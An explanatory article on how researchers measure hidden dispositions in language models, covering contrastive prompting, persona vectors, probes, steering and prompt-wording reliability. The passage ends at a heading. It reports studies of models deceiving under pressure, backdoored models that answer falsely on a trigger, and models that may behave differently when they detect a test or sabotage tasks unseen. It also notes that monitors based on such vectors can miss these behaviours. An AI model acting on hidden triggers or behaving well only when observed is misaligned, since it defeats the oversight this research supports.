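# Measuring dispositions a model will not display when instructed to

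## What is a disposition, and how can a model have one it does not show?

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Some large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to flatter their users, and some tend to invent a reference when they have no real one to give. Researchers commonly try to locate such a tendency inside a model by telling the model to show a trait, telling it to show the opposite, and comparing its internal computations. This method, called contrastive prompting, works only if the model follows both instructions. Some tendencies may never appear in response to instructions, because training suppresses them, because the model declines to perform them, or because they appear only when nothing in the situation suggests a test.

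Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried, for example, to find a vector for "evil" in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download. Such a vector is a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates evil answers from ordinary ones. They put the word "evil" into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's first message. The model refused to produce evil answers, so they had nothing to compare with the ordinary ones and could not get a vector. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, gave the same model 300 scenarios with conflicting motives and outside pressure, in fields such as health care and education. Their basic prompt did not ask for anything false, but a second language model, which read each answer and the reasoning before it, flagged 11% of the answers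 as deceptive. On MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, it flagged 8%. When the prompt asked for incorrect answers, the figure rose to between 66% and 100%, depending on the wording and on which of three benchmarks they used.

A test that begins "act maliciously" would have shown mainly that this model refuses such requests. The refusal is poor evidence about the 8% and the 11%, because those answers came from situations with no such request. The model's behaviour does differ between the two settings, and a test by instruction would have captured only one of them. However, deception and evil are different traits, and neither study shows a single tendency behind both results. A flag also doesn't prove that the model aimed to mislead anyone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring that the misleading effect on the recipient be part of what causes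 the answer and that the aim belong to the model itself. That is hard to establish in scenarios with built-in pressure.

### Finks, masks and the conditional analysis

Philosophers have long studied tendencies that do not show. A glass on a shelf, for example, is fragile even if nothing ever breaks it. The obvious account of such tendencies is the simple conditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out: a thing is disposed to do M when C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed it.

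Under this analysis, we can test for a disposition by bringing about the condition C and watching for the manifestation M. But everyday trait words don't specify C. "Fragile" covers things that shatter when knocked, things that crack when twisted, and perhaps a house of cards that collapses. "Malicious" is at least as unspecific. Someone who tests for malice with the instruction "act maliciously" has chosen receiving that instruction as C, which is not the condition anyone worries about.

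C. B. Martin showed in 1994 that the analysis fails even when C is clear. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device, the electro-fink, that senses a conductor approaching and makes the wire live. The wire would conduct if touched, so the analysis wrongly implies that it is live even before the conductor approaches. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead when a conductor touches it, so the analysis wrongly implies that the wire was already dead. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, noted that a quick enough circuit-breaker does much the same. The wire could deliver a fatal shock, but touching it starts a current that trips the breaker before the shock is complete. A fink is anything that makes the test condition itself remove or create a disposition.

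A mask stops a disposition from showing without removing it. The standard example, from Johnston's *How To Speak of The Colors* (1992), is a fragile glass cup with packing inside it. A cup deforms before it shatters, and the packing prevents the deformation, so the cup would survive a knock even though it is still fragile. Johnston also described the opposite case, mimicking, in which a gold chalice that is not fragile would shatter if dropped because an angel has resolved to shatter it.

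Similar oddities arise in testing language models. An instruction to be malicious becomes part of the text the model is working from, and it can change everything the model writes afterwards. It may create a malicious tendency that lasts as long as the conversation, much as the electro-fink temporarily makes the dead wire live. Or it may produce malicious sentences with no such tendency behind them, as a script does with an actor. The output may look the same either way, and it does not show how the model behaves without the instruction.

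To repair the analysis, Lewis proposed that a disposition rests on a causal basis, a property inside the thing. A fragile glass has a property that, together with a blow, would cause it to break if the glass kept that property for long enough. This deals with the circuit-breaker but not the packing, since the packed cup keeps its structure throughout and still does not break. Johnston deals with packing by simply stipulating that masks do not count. Lewis's idea is still appealing for language models because, if a tendency has a basis inside the model, a researcher might find that basis while the behaviour stays hidden.

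David Manley and Ryan Wasserman instead proposed that a thing is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible C-cases. Anyone who reports a deception rate is doing something similar. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody has a good way to decide which cases count and for how much. Rates for language models vary with the cases chosen. With the same basic prompt, gpt-oss-20b produced no flagged answers on the third benchmark that Asad and colleagues used, a set of ethical dilemmas. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software work, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rate of 2.5% on tasks for "active" deception and 44% on tasks for "passive" deception. A model may have a deception rate only relative to some set of situations.

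### Suppressed, refused, or conditional on being unobserved

A model can have a disposition that it does not show in at least three ways, and they call for different tests.

A model may have a disposition that training has suppressed. A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text, including flattery and threats. Developers then post-train it on example answers and ratings of its own answers, which makes it helpful and makes some kinds of output rare. The model may still be capable of producing them. When Zeng and colleagues added trait vectors to the internal numbers of two models, the largest increases were in traits that the models showed little of by default, including sycophancy and hallucination. This is consistent with a masked disposition, but also with mimicking, because the added vectors may themselves have produced the traits. The result therefore cannot settle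 whether the unmodified model had a tendency that training was suppressing.

A model may not show a disposition because it refuses to perform the behaviour when asked. The request triggers the refusal, so the behaviour might still occur when nobody asks for it. However, a model with no malicious disposition would also refuse to act maliciously, so a refusal alone is not enough to distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one.

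Suppression and refusal both raise a difficulty that the packed cup does not. Johnston's packing is separate from the cup, whereas post-training alters the model itself, so the block is as much a part of the model as the tendency is. Philosophers disagree about whether a thing can have a disposition together with a built-in block on it. Sungho Choi, who thinks it cannot, imagines an object that has the structure of a fragile glass but also an inner feature that would remove that structure at the first blow. Choi holds that this object is not fragile, and several other philosophers disagree. For anyone assessing risk, whether the blocked tendency counts as a disposition may matter less than how easily the block can be removed. In gpt-oss-20b it is fairly easy to remove, since someone had already published a retrained version that will produce the evil answers, and Zeng and colleagues used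 that version to get their vector.

Finally, the disposition may be conditional on being unobserved. Johnston describes a shy chameleon that is green in the dark but turns red whenever someone is about to look at it, so looking never reveals the green. Rhodopsin, the pigment in the retina's rods, is a real counterpart. It is crimson until light bleaches it, so good viewing conditions destroy its colour. People know that it is crimson because they have looked at it in light too dim to bleach it.

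The observer's presence may not be a mask. Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by denying that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed to break when struck *without packing*, and the conditional for that is true. Many philosophers find this strained as an account of glass, but it is quite natural for a model that misbehaves only when it seems to be unobserved. Asad and colleagues worked with models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. The models they kept for analysis were right at least 90% of the time without the trigger and at most 60% of the time with it. These models have a disposition to answer falsely when the trigger is present, and there need not be a general disposition to answer falsely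 that something is holding back. If the trigger were instead the absence of any sign of a test, the model would behave well under observation, also without a mask.

What a researcher should do depends on which of the two descriptions applies. If a mask hides the disposition, the researcher should try to remove the mask, but if the disposition has a narrow trigger, there is nothing to remove, and the researcher has to supply the trigger or find the basis of the disposition while the trigger is absent. An instruction to act maliciously does neither, and it is a fairly clear sign of a test. Whether models recognise tests and behave differently in them is an empirical question.

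Lewis held that exact internal duplicates, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. Unlike a glass, a language model is routinely duplicated exactly, and the copy tested in a laboratory can be the same file as the copy that serves the public. If so, Lewis's principle implies that the tested copy has every disposition of the public one, even if it behaves impeccably throughout the test.

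### Being able to and tending to

When gpt-oss-20b gives false answers on request, it shows that it has the ability to mislead. On the traditional account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), someone has the ability to do a thing if they would do it if they tried. Some philosophers count abilities as a special kind of disposition, the disposition to do something when trying to do it. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) examines the problems with this view. Even on this view, the trigger for an ability is trying, while the trigger for dishonesty is a situation, perhaps one where the truth is awkward, so a person can be very good at lying and still rarely lie.

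Philosophers attribute abilities only to agents, and it is doubtful that a language model tries to do anything in their sense. But an instruction plays roughly the same part as trying. When a model is instructed to produce a behaviour, its output shows how well it performs the task, unless it underperforms on purpose. A model that refuses still has the ability, just as a trained tennis player without a racquet or a court still knows how to serve but can't do so at that moment.

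People who evaluate AI systems make the same distinction between capabilities and propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines them informally as what a system can do and what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that considering a system's propensities as well as its capabilities improved predictions of its performance. For instance, a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion. Yet even to measure tendencies, the *Battery* suggests using instructions, with system prompts that shift the model from −3 to +3, and scoring what it does to place it on the scales.

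### Some terms for looking inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Every token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for it, called activations. Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, has 80 layers with 8,192 activations per token at each, so a token's activations at one layer can be pictured as a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. If the activations for honest and deceptive answers tend to fall in different parts of that space, the line from the honest average to the deceptive average is a direction, or vector, for deception.

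A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether an answer is deceptive, from a model's activations. Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained probes on answers that Llama-3.1-70B had given without any instruction to deceive. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.98 on similar answers not used in training. A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If only one answer in a thousand is deceptive, it may flag more honest answers than deceptive ones.

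Steering means adding or subtracting a vector from the activations while the model writes, to see how its behaviour changes. Unlike a probe, steering can show that a direction helps cause a behaviour. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for unrelated directions to −1 for opposite ones. In thousands of dimensions, the similarity between two random directions is nearly always close to 0, so even a moderate value can be good evidence that two directions are related. Luikham found a similarity of about 0.5 between the directions for instructed and uninstructed deception, where chance would give 0.01.

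Much of this work depends on a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers, often from 0 to 100. Judges are cheap to run but make mistakes. Luikham rated 120 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on whether they contained a fabrication in 85% of cases. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b to judge a set of answers that included its own, and acknowledge that this could bias the scores.

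A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a hidden trait. The models that answer falsely after an informal greeting are an example. Because the researchers know what the trait is, they can check whether a method finds it. However, a planted trait may be easier to find than one that arose unnoticed in ordinary training.

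## How does contrastive prompting extract a trait?

Contrastive prompting turns a short description of a trait into a trait vector. Much recent work follows the version Runjin Chen and colleagues published in *Persona Vectors* (2025), so researchers often call the result a persona vector.

### From two words to hundreds of answers

An early form of the method, called activation addition, needed only two prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer, and added the difference to the activations for a new prompt. The unmodified model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model continued it with a declaration of love.

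*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) used such directions both to read a model's state and to control it. It also described a stricter test than steering, one that requires a researcher to remove a direction and see the behaviour fail before concluding that the behaviour depends on it.

A single pair of prompts can differ in many ways besides the intended one. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) therefore used many multiple-choice questions for each behaviour. They ran each question twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter. The vector for the behaviour is the average difference in activations at the answer letter. Adding the vector for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, to Llama 2 13B Chat raised the average probability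 of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector only changed the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

In that design the researchers type the answer letter themselves, so it does not matter whether the model would have chosen it. In Chen and colleagues' method, the model instead writes the examples in its own words. This suits traits that show in tone and content, but it works only if the model follows its instructions.

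### The procedure

First, a language model usually turns the description of the trait into prompts and questions. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) used Claude Haiku 3.5 to write five pairs of opposed system prompts for each trait. For empathy, one prompt called for "deep understanding" and "genuine care", and the other for detachment and a focus on facts. Using several pairs makes the result depend less on any one wording. The instructions for undesirable traits are just as blunt. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) told models that their responses "should demonstrate evil intentions".

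The questions must be ones that a model with the trait would answer differently from a model without it. Asking for the capital of France would not work, because a kind model and a cruel one would give the same answer. For empathy, Karny and colleagues asked how the model would support a close friend who had unexpectedly lost a job. For evil, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, where the evil answer is to keep the money and return the wallet. Karny and colleagues put 40 questions per trait to a small Llama model under each of the ten system prompts, which produced 400 answers per trait.

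A judge model then scores every answer for the trait from 0 to 100. Karny and colleagues kept an answer to a positive prompt only if it scored above 50, and an answer to a negative prompt only if it scored below 50. Wu and Henriksson also required a score of at least 50 for coherence, which removes garbled text. Without the trait filter, answers in which the model ignored its instruction would weaken the contrast, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues consider the filter necessary for getting a meaningful direction at all. But it also discards information about how often the model refuses. If a model obeys an instruction to be evil in ten answers and refuses in ninety, the ninety refusals don't affect the vector.

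For each answer that passes, the researchers record the activations at every layer and average them over the answer's tokens. *SYNC* (2026) gives the reason for averaging, which is that a persona belongs to a response as a whole and not to any single token. At a given layer, let h(x) be this average for answer x. Let n⁺ be the number of positive answers that passed the judge and n⁻ the number of negative ones. The trait vector at that layer is

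v = (1/n⁺) Σ⁺ h(x) − (1/n⁻) Σ⁻ h(x)

where Σ⁺ is a sum over the positive answers and Σ⁻ a sum over the negative ones. Whatever the two sets have in common, such as the language and the topics of the questions, roughly cancels. Whatever differs consistently between them remains. That includes the trait, but it can also include differences in length or style, and traces of the instruction itself.

The extracted vector also depends on the comparison prompt. Standard vectors run from the opposite of a trait to the trait, but *BILLY* (2025) replaces the negative prompt with a neutral one, "You are a helpful assistant", so its vectors run from the model's ordinary behaviour to the persona.

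The procedure gives one vector per layer, and researchers usually pick one layer. Wu and Henriksson chose one about halfway through each model. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, steered at many layers, one at a time, and chose the one that raised the trait most while the text stayed coherent. Choosing a layer for its effect on behaviour makes a later steering test easier to pass, at least on similar questions.

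### A worked example

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a researcher wants a vector for sycophancy and samples three answers under each instruction. The answers to "flatter the user" have average activations of (5, 5), (7, 3) and (2, 2). In the third answer the model politely disagreed with the user, so the judge gives it 20 out of 100 and the researcher drops it. The other two average (6, 4). The answers to "be candid" are at (1, 2), (3, 0) and (2, 1). All three pass, and they average (2, 1). The vector is

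v = (6, 4) − (2, 1) = (4, 3)

and its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5. If the researcher had kept the failed answer, the vector would have been about (2.7, 2.3), which is shorter and points in a slightly different direction.

To project a new answer onto the vector (4, 3), the researcher multiplies the matching coordinates, adds the products and divides by the vector's length. An answer at (5, 2) scores (5 × 4 + 2 × 3) / 5 = 5.2. The sycophantic average scores 7.2 and the candid average 2.2, so the new answer is a little closer to the sycophantic average. The score is hard to interpret without these averages, because even the candid average is above zero.

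Steering replaces the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. With α = 0.5, the answer at (5, 2) moves to (7, 3.5) and its projection rises to 7.7. With α = −0.5, it moves to (3, 0.5) and the projection falls to 2.7. These projections follow from the arithmetic, but the effect on the text depends on how the later layers process the altered activations, so researchers have to test whether the text becomes more flattering or more candid.

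### Monitoring, steering and screening

Researchers use trait vectors to monitor a model, to steer it, and to screen the data they train it on.

Monitoring means projecting activations onto the vector and treating the result as a reading of the trait. Karny and colleagues did this with the last token of a chatbot's system prompt, before the chatbot had written anything. To check the readings, they had Claude write system prompts with instructions to show each trait at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the readings for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. So the projection tracks the requested level, at least for some traits. This check did not compare the readings with the chatbots' later behavior, and it provides no evidence about tendencies they were not instructed to show.

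A projection can also be predictive for reasons unrelated to its label. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for eight reasoning roles, such as planner and verifier, and projected a model's activations onto them at every step of its reasoning. The projections helped predict whether the final answer would be correct, but projections onto random directions did about as well.

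The evidence for steering is stronger, but it varies by trait. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took vectors from the standard positive and negative instructions and added them to three small models at a range of strengths. The table gives the highest average trait score, out of 100, that each vector reached while average coherence stayed at 75 or above.

| Trait | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
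|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 63.6 | 89.9 | 86.1 |
| Hallucination | 57.3 | 98.7 | 97.2 |
| Evil | 4.7 | 3.3 | 21.2 |

The vectors could make these models very sycophantic, but they could hardly make them evil without also making them incoherent. This is a problem for safety work, where malice matters more than sycophancy. A steering system that Jin and colleagues trained on examples of the traits reached evil scores of 43 to 72 with the same coherence limit, so the models were able to write coherent evil text. The weak results reflect the vectors more than the models' abilities.

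Subtracting a vector can reduce a trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three models. Trait expression started between 4% and 34% and fell below 6% in every case, so some of the reductions were small. In one case, hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, the coherence score also fell to 40%.

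Some effects of steering may come from disrupting the model in general. When Wu and Henriksson steered Qwen3-4B while it answered school exam questions, its answers got worse even when they steered it towards good qualities such as factual accuracy. Comparing against random vectors of the same length helps separate the effect of a particular direction from the effect of any disturbance of that size.

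Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the directions last through training. They extracted vectors from published early versions of OLMo-3-7B, the earliest only 0.22% of the way through pretraining, and these vectors still steered the finished chat model. This is consistent with post-training suppressing traits without erasing them, although, as with any steering result, the added vector may itself be producing the behaviour.

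Developers can screen training data by projecting each example onto a trait vector and removing those likely to push a model towards an unwanted trait. *DataShield* (2026) tests a similar method that uses a direction for compliance with requests instead of a trait vector. After training on the 1,000 examples scored as riskiest, two models complied with harmful requests far more often, while training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples preserved their safety. This supports screening by projection in general, but does not show that vectors for traits such as malice would work as well.

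Developers can also add a trait vector during training and remove it afterwards. Supplying the trait this way is meant to reduce how much the model learns it from the data. Tang and colleagues tried this while training models on data full of hallucinations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest setting left hallucination at 77% but cut the success rate of one set of harmful requests from 72% to 4%, so the "hallucination" vector changed refusals far more than hallucinations. The training data had weakened refusals, and the vector may mostly have counteracted that. A vector's name comes from the instructions used to make it, but its effects can be much broader.

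### The Assistant Axis

Most trait vectors come from comparing two instructed performances. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead compared a model's default character, the helpful assistant that post-training produces, with other roles. They prompted three models to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and collected 1,200 answers for each. They also collected 1,200 default answers, some with no system prompt and some with a prompt such as "Respond as yourself". The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default answers minus the average for the roles that the models fully played.

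Lu and colleagues looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. On the most important direction, scaled from 0 to 1 across all the roles, the default character was within 0.03 of one end. Roles such as reviewer and consultant were at the same end, and ghosts and bards were at the other. The default was much nearer the middle on the next nine directions. When the researchers repeated the analysis with traits, conscientious, methodical and calm were at one end, and flippant and bitter were at the other.

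This suggests a problem for measuring traits a model has by default. Telling a conscientious model to be conscientious changes little, so most of the contrast has to come from telling it to be careless. The vector then mainly describes how the model acts out carelessness. Results from Zeng and colleagues are consistent with this. Both of their models already scored high on all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, and steering raised the scores by only about 2 to 4 points on average. This may be partly because scores near the top of a 100-point scale have little room to rise.

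The axis has an advantage over ordinary trait vectors because the default answers involve little or no acting. It can also detect changes that happen without any instruction to play a role. All three models drifted away from the assistant end in simulated conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in discussions about the nature of AI. The further a model was from that end, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question afterwards, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

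Distance from the default character doesn't identify a trait. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis also may not reveal a bad tendency in the default character itself. An assistant that sabotages certain tasks while remaining polite and methodical may never leave the assistant end of the axis.

### What the method takes for granted

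Using a trait vector to measure a disposition assumes that the model will produce positive examples. It need not produce many, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from stages of training at which few answers passed the judge could steer as strongly as later ones. But a model that refuses every time, as gpt-oss-20b did with "evil", leaves no examples to average. At the earliest stages of training, the model Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied could not yet write usable examples, and they acknowledge that the directions may have existed before their method could find them. Occasional refusals can also do harm, because they leave only answers to the questions on which the model complied. Karny and colleagues suspect that refusals made their vectors for safety-related traits less accurate.

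The researcher also has to assume that performing a trait uses the same internal processes as having it. Steering cannot show whether this is true. Suppose a model has one direction for playing a villain and a separate process that leads it to harm people unprompted. Adding the villain direction would produce malicious text that the judge would score highly, but a monitor for that direction could miss the unprompted harm.

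Some evidence suggests that playing a character changes how a model represents a trait. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports extracting vectors for the same traits while models played different characters. The assertiveness vector, for example, varied with the character, and such variation accompanied differences in how well the vectors steered and how well probes worked. An instruction to be evil also gives the model a character to play, so the resulting vector may describe that character rather than any malice the model has without the instruction.

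## How much does the result depend on how the prompts are worded?

Suppose two people extract a vector for malice from the same model, and one writes "act maliciously" where the other writes "behave with evil intent". If their results differ greatly, at least one of them reflects the phrasing more than the model. Psychologists call a measure reliable if changes that should not matter leave the result roughly the same. Researchers need to establish reliability before they ask about validity, which is whether the method measures the right thing (here, malice rather than only a villain's part), because a score that depends mainly on the phrasing cannot be a good measure of anything else.

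### Splitting a score into its sources

Essay marks have the same problem. A student's mark depends on how well the student writes, but also on the essay question and on who marks it. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a way to estimate how much each of these contributes. It is still one of the three main theories of measurement in *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for the field. Researchers have several students answer several questions, and have several markers grade every answer. They then estimate how much of the variance in the marks, a measure of how spread out the marks are, comes from the students, the questions, the markers and the combinations of these.

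Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, gives an invented example in which real differences between students have a variance of 0.25. Some questions are harder than others, but that affects all students alike and does not change their ranking. The ranking does change when one student does better on the first question and another on the second, and this interaction between students and questions has a variance of 0.15. The interaction between students and markers is only 0.04, and a further 0.12 is unexplained. With one question and one marker, the reliability of the ranking is

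0.25 / (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.12) ≈ 0.45

where 1 would be perfect. Averaging over more questions or more markers shrinks the corresponding error terms, so three questions and two markers give 0.74. But an unlimited number of markers, all reading answers to a single question, would give only 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.15), or about 0.63. More marking cannot correct for the choice of question.

### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

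In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) applied this theory to vectors for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers make these vectors much as they make trait vectors, by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that describe ordinary use. Some had used them to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

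Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, and put each of the twelve around the same task texts. Pairing every test description with every ordinary one gives 36 vectors per model that differ only in the wording of the descriptions. Each vector's score measures how well it separates 400 other prompts, some from a test and some from real users. The score is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer, so 0 means no separation and 0.5 means perfect separation.

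The main results come from four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The table gives their scores for three of the 36 wordings. All three describe a test in the same way, as a session that an oversight team watches live, and differ only in how they describe ordinary use.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with model size |
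|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Of the 36 wordings, 21 gave a positive correlation between awareness and size, and 15 gave a negative one. A researcher who chose the first wording would conclude that awareness grows with size, while one who chose the third would conclude that it shrinks. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends, and both of their correlations fall within the range Noël found.

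A correlation across four models could easily be noise. To check, Noël split the 400 prompts into halves and calculated each wording's trend on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.87, after a correction for the smaller number of prompts, so the trends do not depend much on which prompts a researcher scores, though they could still depend on these four models.

The vectors also varied with the wording. Two vectors from the same wording but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while vectors from different wordings averaged 0.37. Noël estimates that 27% of the variation in the vectors' directions is common to all the wordings, 40% is specific to the description of the test, and 32% is specific to the description of ordinary use. By these estimates, most of a single-wording vector comes from its wording.

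### More items or more wordings

Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from consistent differences between the models. Most of the rest came from interaction between model and wording, meaning that the models' ranking changed with the wording. The smallest model scored highest under 11 of the 36 wordings, and the largest under 14.

Noël's figures show why a longer test would not fix this. If we set the variance between models to 1, they imply a variance of about 47 for the interaction between models and wordings, and about 3.5 for the interaction between models and test items. With one wording and unlimited items, reliability can rise only to

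1 / (1 + 47) ≈ 0.02

which is barely above the 0.018 of the usual design. With unlimited wordings, and the items in four blocks as in Noël's study, it can rise to

1 / (1 + 3.5/4) ≈ 0.53

or 0.54 before rounding. That is still below 0.80, a common minimum. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would reach 0.80 if models really differ by as much as published scores suggest. A stricter analysis, which treats the two sides of the contrast separately, calls for 56 descriptions of a test.

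Technical choices that papers rarely mention also affected the results. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit one published description but differed in details such as which layers and tokens they used. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source in that analysis. At one point in the project, changing how a file encoded line breaks reversed a main result.

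The 0.8% may not apply to trait vectors in general. It comes from four small models in one family, and if those models are about equally aware of tests, differences between them would account for little of the variance, even with an excellent measure. When Noël repeated the study on two other families, the models' share of the variance was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2. In both families, some wordings again gave a positive trend and others a negative one, although 83% gave a positive trend in OLMo-2. Noël also deliberately varied the wordings, and the prompts researchers actually write might vary less. The study included only one other concept, refusal, which Noël used for a narrower check.

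The vectors also differ from most trait vectors in that they come from activations on the prompt, which contains the wording itself, whereas Chen and colleagues' method averages over the model's answers. Using only the prompt's last token made little difference to Noël's result, but that doesn't show that answers are as sensitive to wording as prompts are, and some evidence suggests they may be less so. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) scored three models on five personality traits from their activations, and the scores varied less across rewordings than the models' questionnaire answers did. This is encouraging, but a score can be stable because it hardly responds to anything, so the scores also need to differ more between models than between wordings.

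Prompts do not always matter this much. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) used generalizability theory to compare language models under three prompting strategies, including one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and found that prompting strategy accounted for little of the variance. The effect of wording therefore needs to be estimated for each measure.

### Different vectors can steer alike

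If wording changes a vector this much, it might also change steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. One set tests short-sightedness with choices such as $10 now or $100 in a week. Braun built vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples, or an answer already filled in.

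Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors' average effects were similar. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type of prompt also tended to be easy to steer with the others. Agreement on individual questions was much weaker, and some types of prompt even tended to work on different questions. With every type, between 29% and 43% of the answers moved in the wrong direction. For example, adding the vector for short-sightedness could make the model more likely to wait for the $100.

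Braun concludes that the main problem is how the model represents a behaviour, not how the prompt describes it. Steering worked best when the differences between individual pairs of prompts pointed the same way, and when positive and negative examples overlapped little along the vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) also found that separation between positive and negative examples predicts steering across a range of settings. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no such relationship across 50 behaviours, but it measured the average gap between the two groups, while Braun divided the gap by the spread within each group. The results may not conflict, because two groups can be far apart on average and still overlap.

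Agreement between pairs can also be misleading. When Braun's prompts included an instruction, ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as the full set, but steering was no more reliable. The pairs may have agreed so well because every positive prompt contained the same instruction. Noël's wording was also constant, which may explain the 0.9995.

Results from generated text also suggest that steering still works when the prompts change. In *PERSONA* (2026), several language models wrote the contrasting prompts, and the resulting vectors were about equally good at steering Llama-3-8B. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil from character descriptions, dialogue and narration, and each vector also made generated text in the other two formats more evil.

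### Why steering cannot identify the right vector

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) offers an explanation for how such different vectors can have the same effect. A model's later layers may not respond when its activations change in certain directions. Adding one of these directions to a steering vector gives a new vector that points elsewhere but produces the same output. There are infinitely many such vectors, so the one the model itself uses is not identifiable, meaning that the effects of steering cannot show which it is.

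Braun's and Noël's findings can both be right, because the wording of the prompts can matter little for steering but a great deal for measurement. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the later layers use only the first, and two wordings produce the vectors (3, 0) and (3, 4). Steering with either vector has the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.6. But if two answers have activations (1, 5) and (4, 0), they score 1 and 4 when projected onto (3, 0), and 4.6 and 2.4 when projected onto (3, 4), so their ranking reverses.

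The proof applies to a researcher who works at a single layer, and it treats the later layers as linear, an approximation that works best for small changes. It also requires directions that don't affect the later layers' output. For the vectors to be equivalent in general, this would have to hold for every prompt, but a direction that has no effect on one prompt may affect another.

The experiments are suggestive but do not show that the outputs are identical. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, including formality and truthfulness, then added random directions at right angles to each steering vector. Classifiers that scored the text for the trait found mostly negligible differences. But the random directions did change the models' raw scores for the next token. In Qwen, adding one as long as the steering vector changed the scores about as much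 as the original steering had.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each vector with one extracted by a different method. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but similar effects on the classifier's score. It would be surprising if vectors pointing in such different directions both made text more positive, and their effects would also look similar if neither vector changed the score much. The argument that steering alone cannot identify a vector is more convincing than these experiments.

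### What a defensible extraction reports

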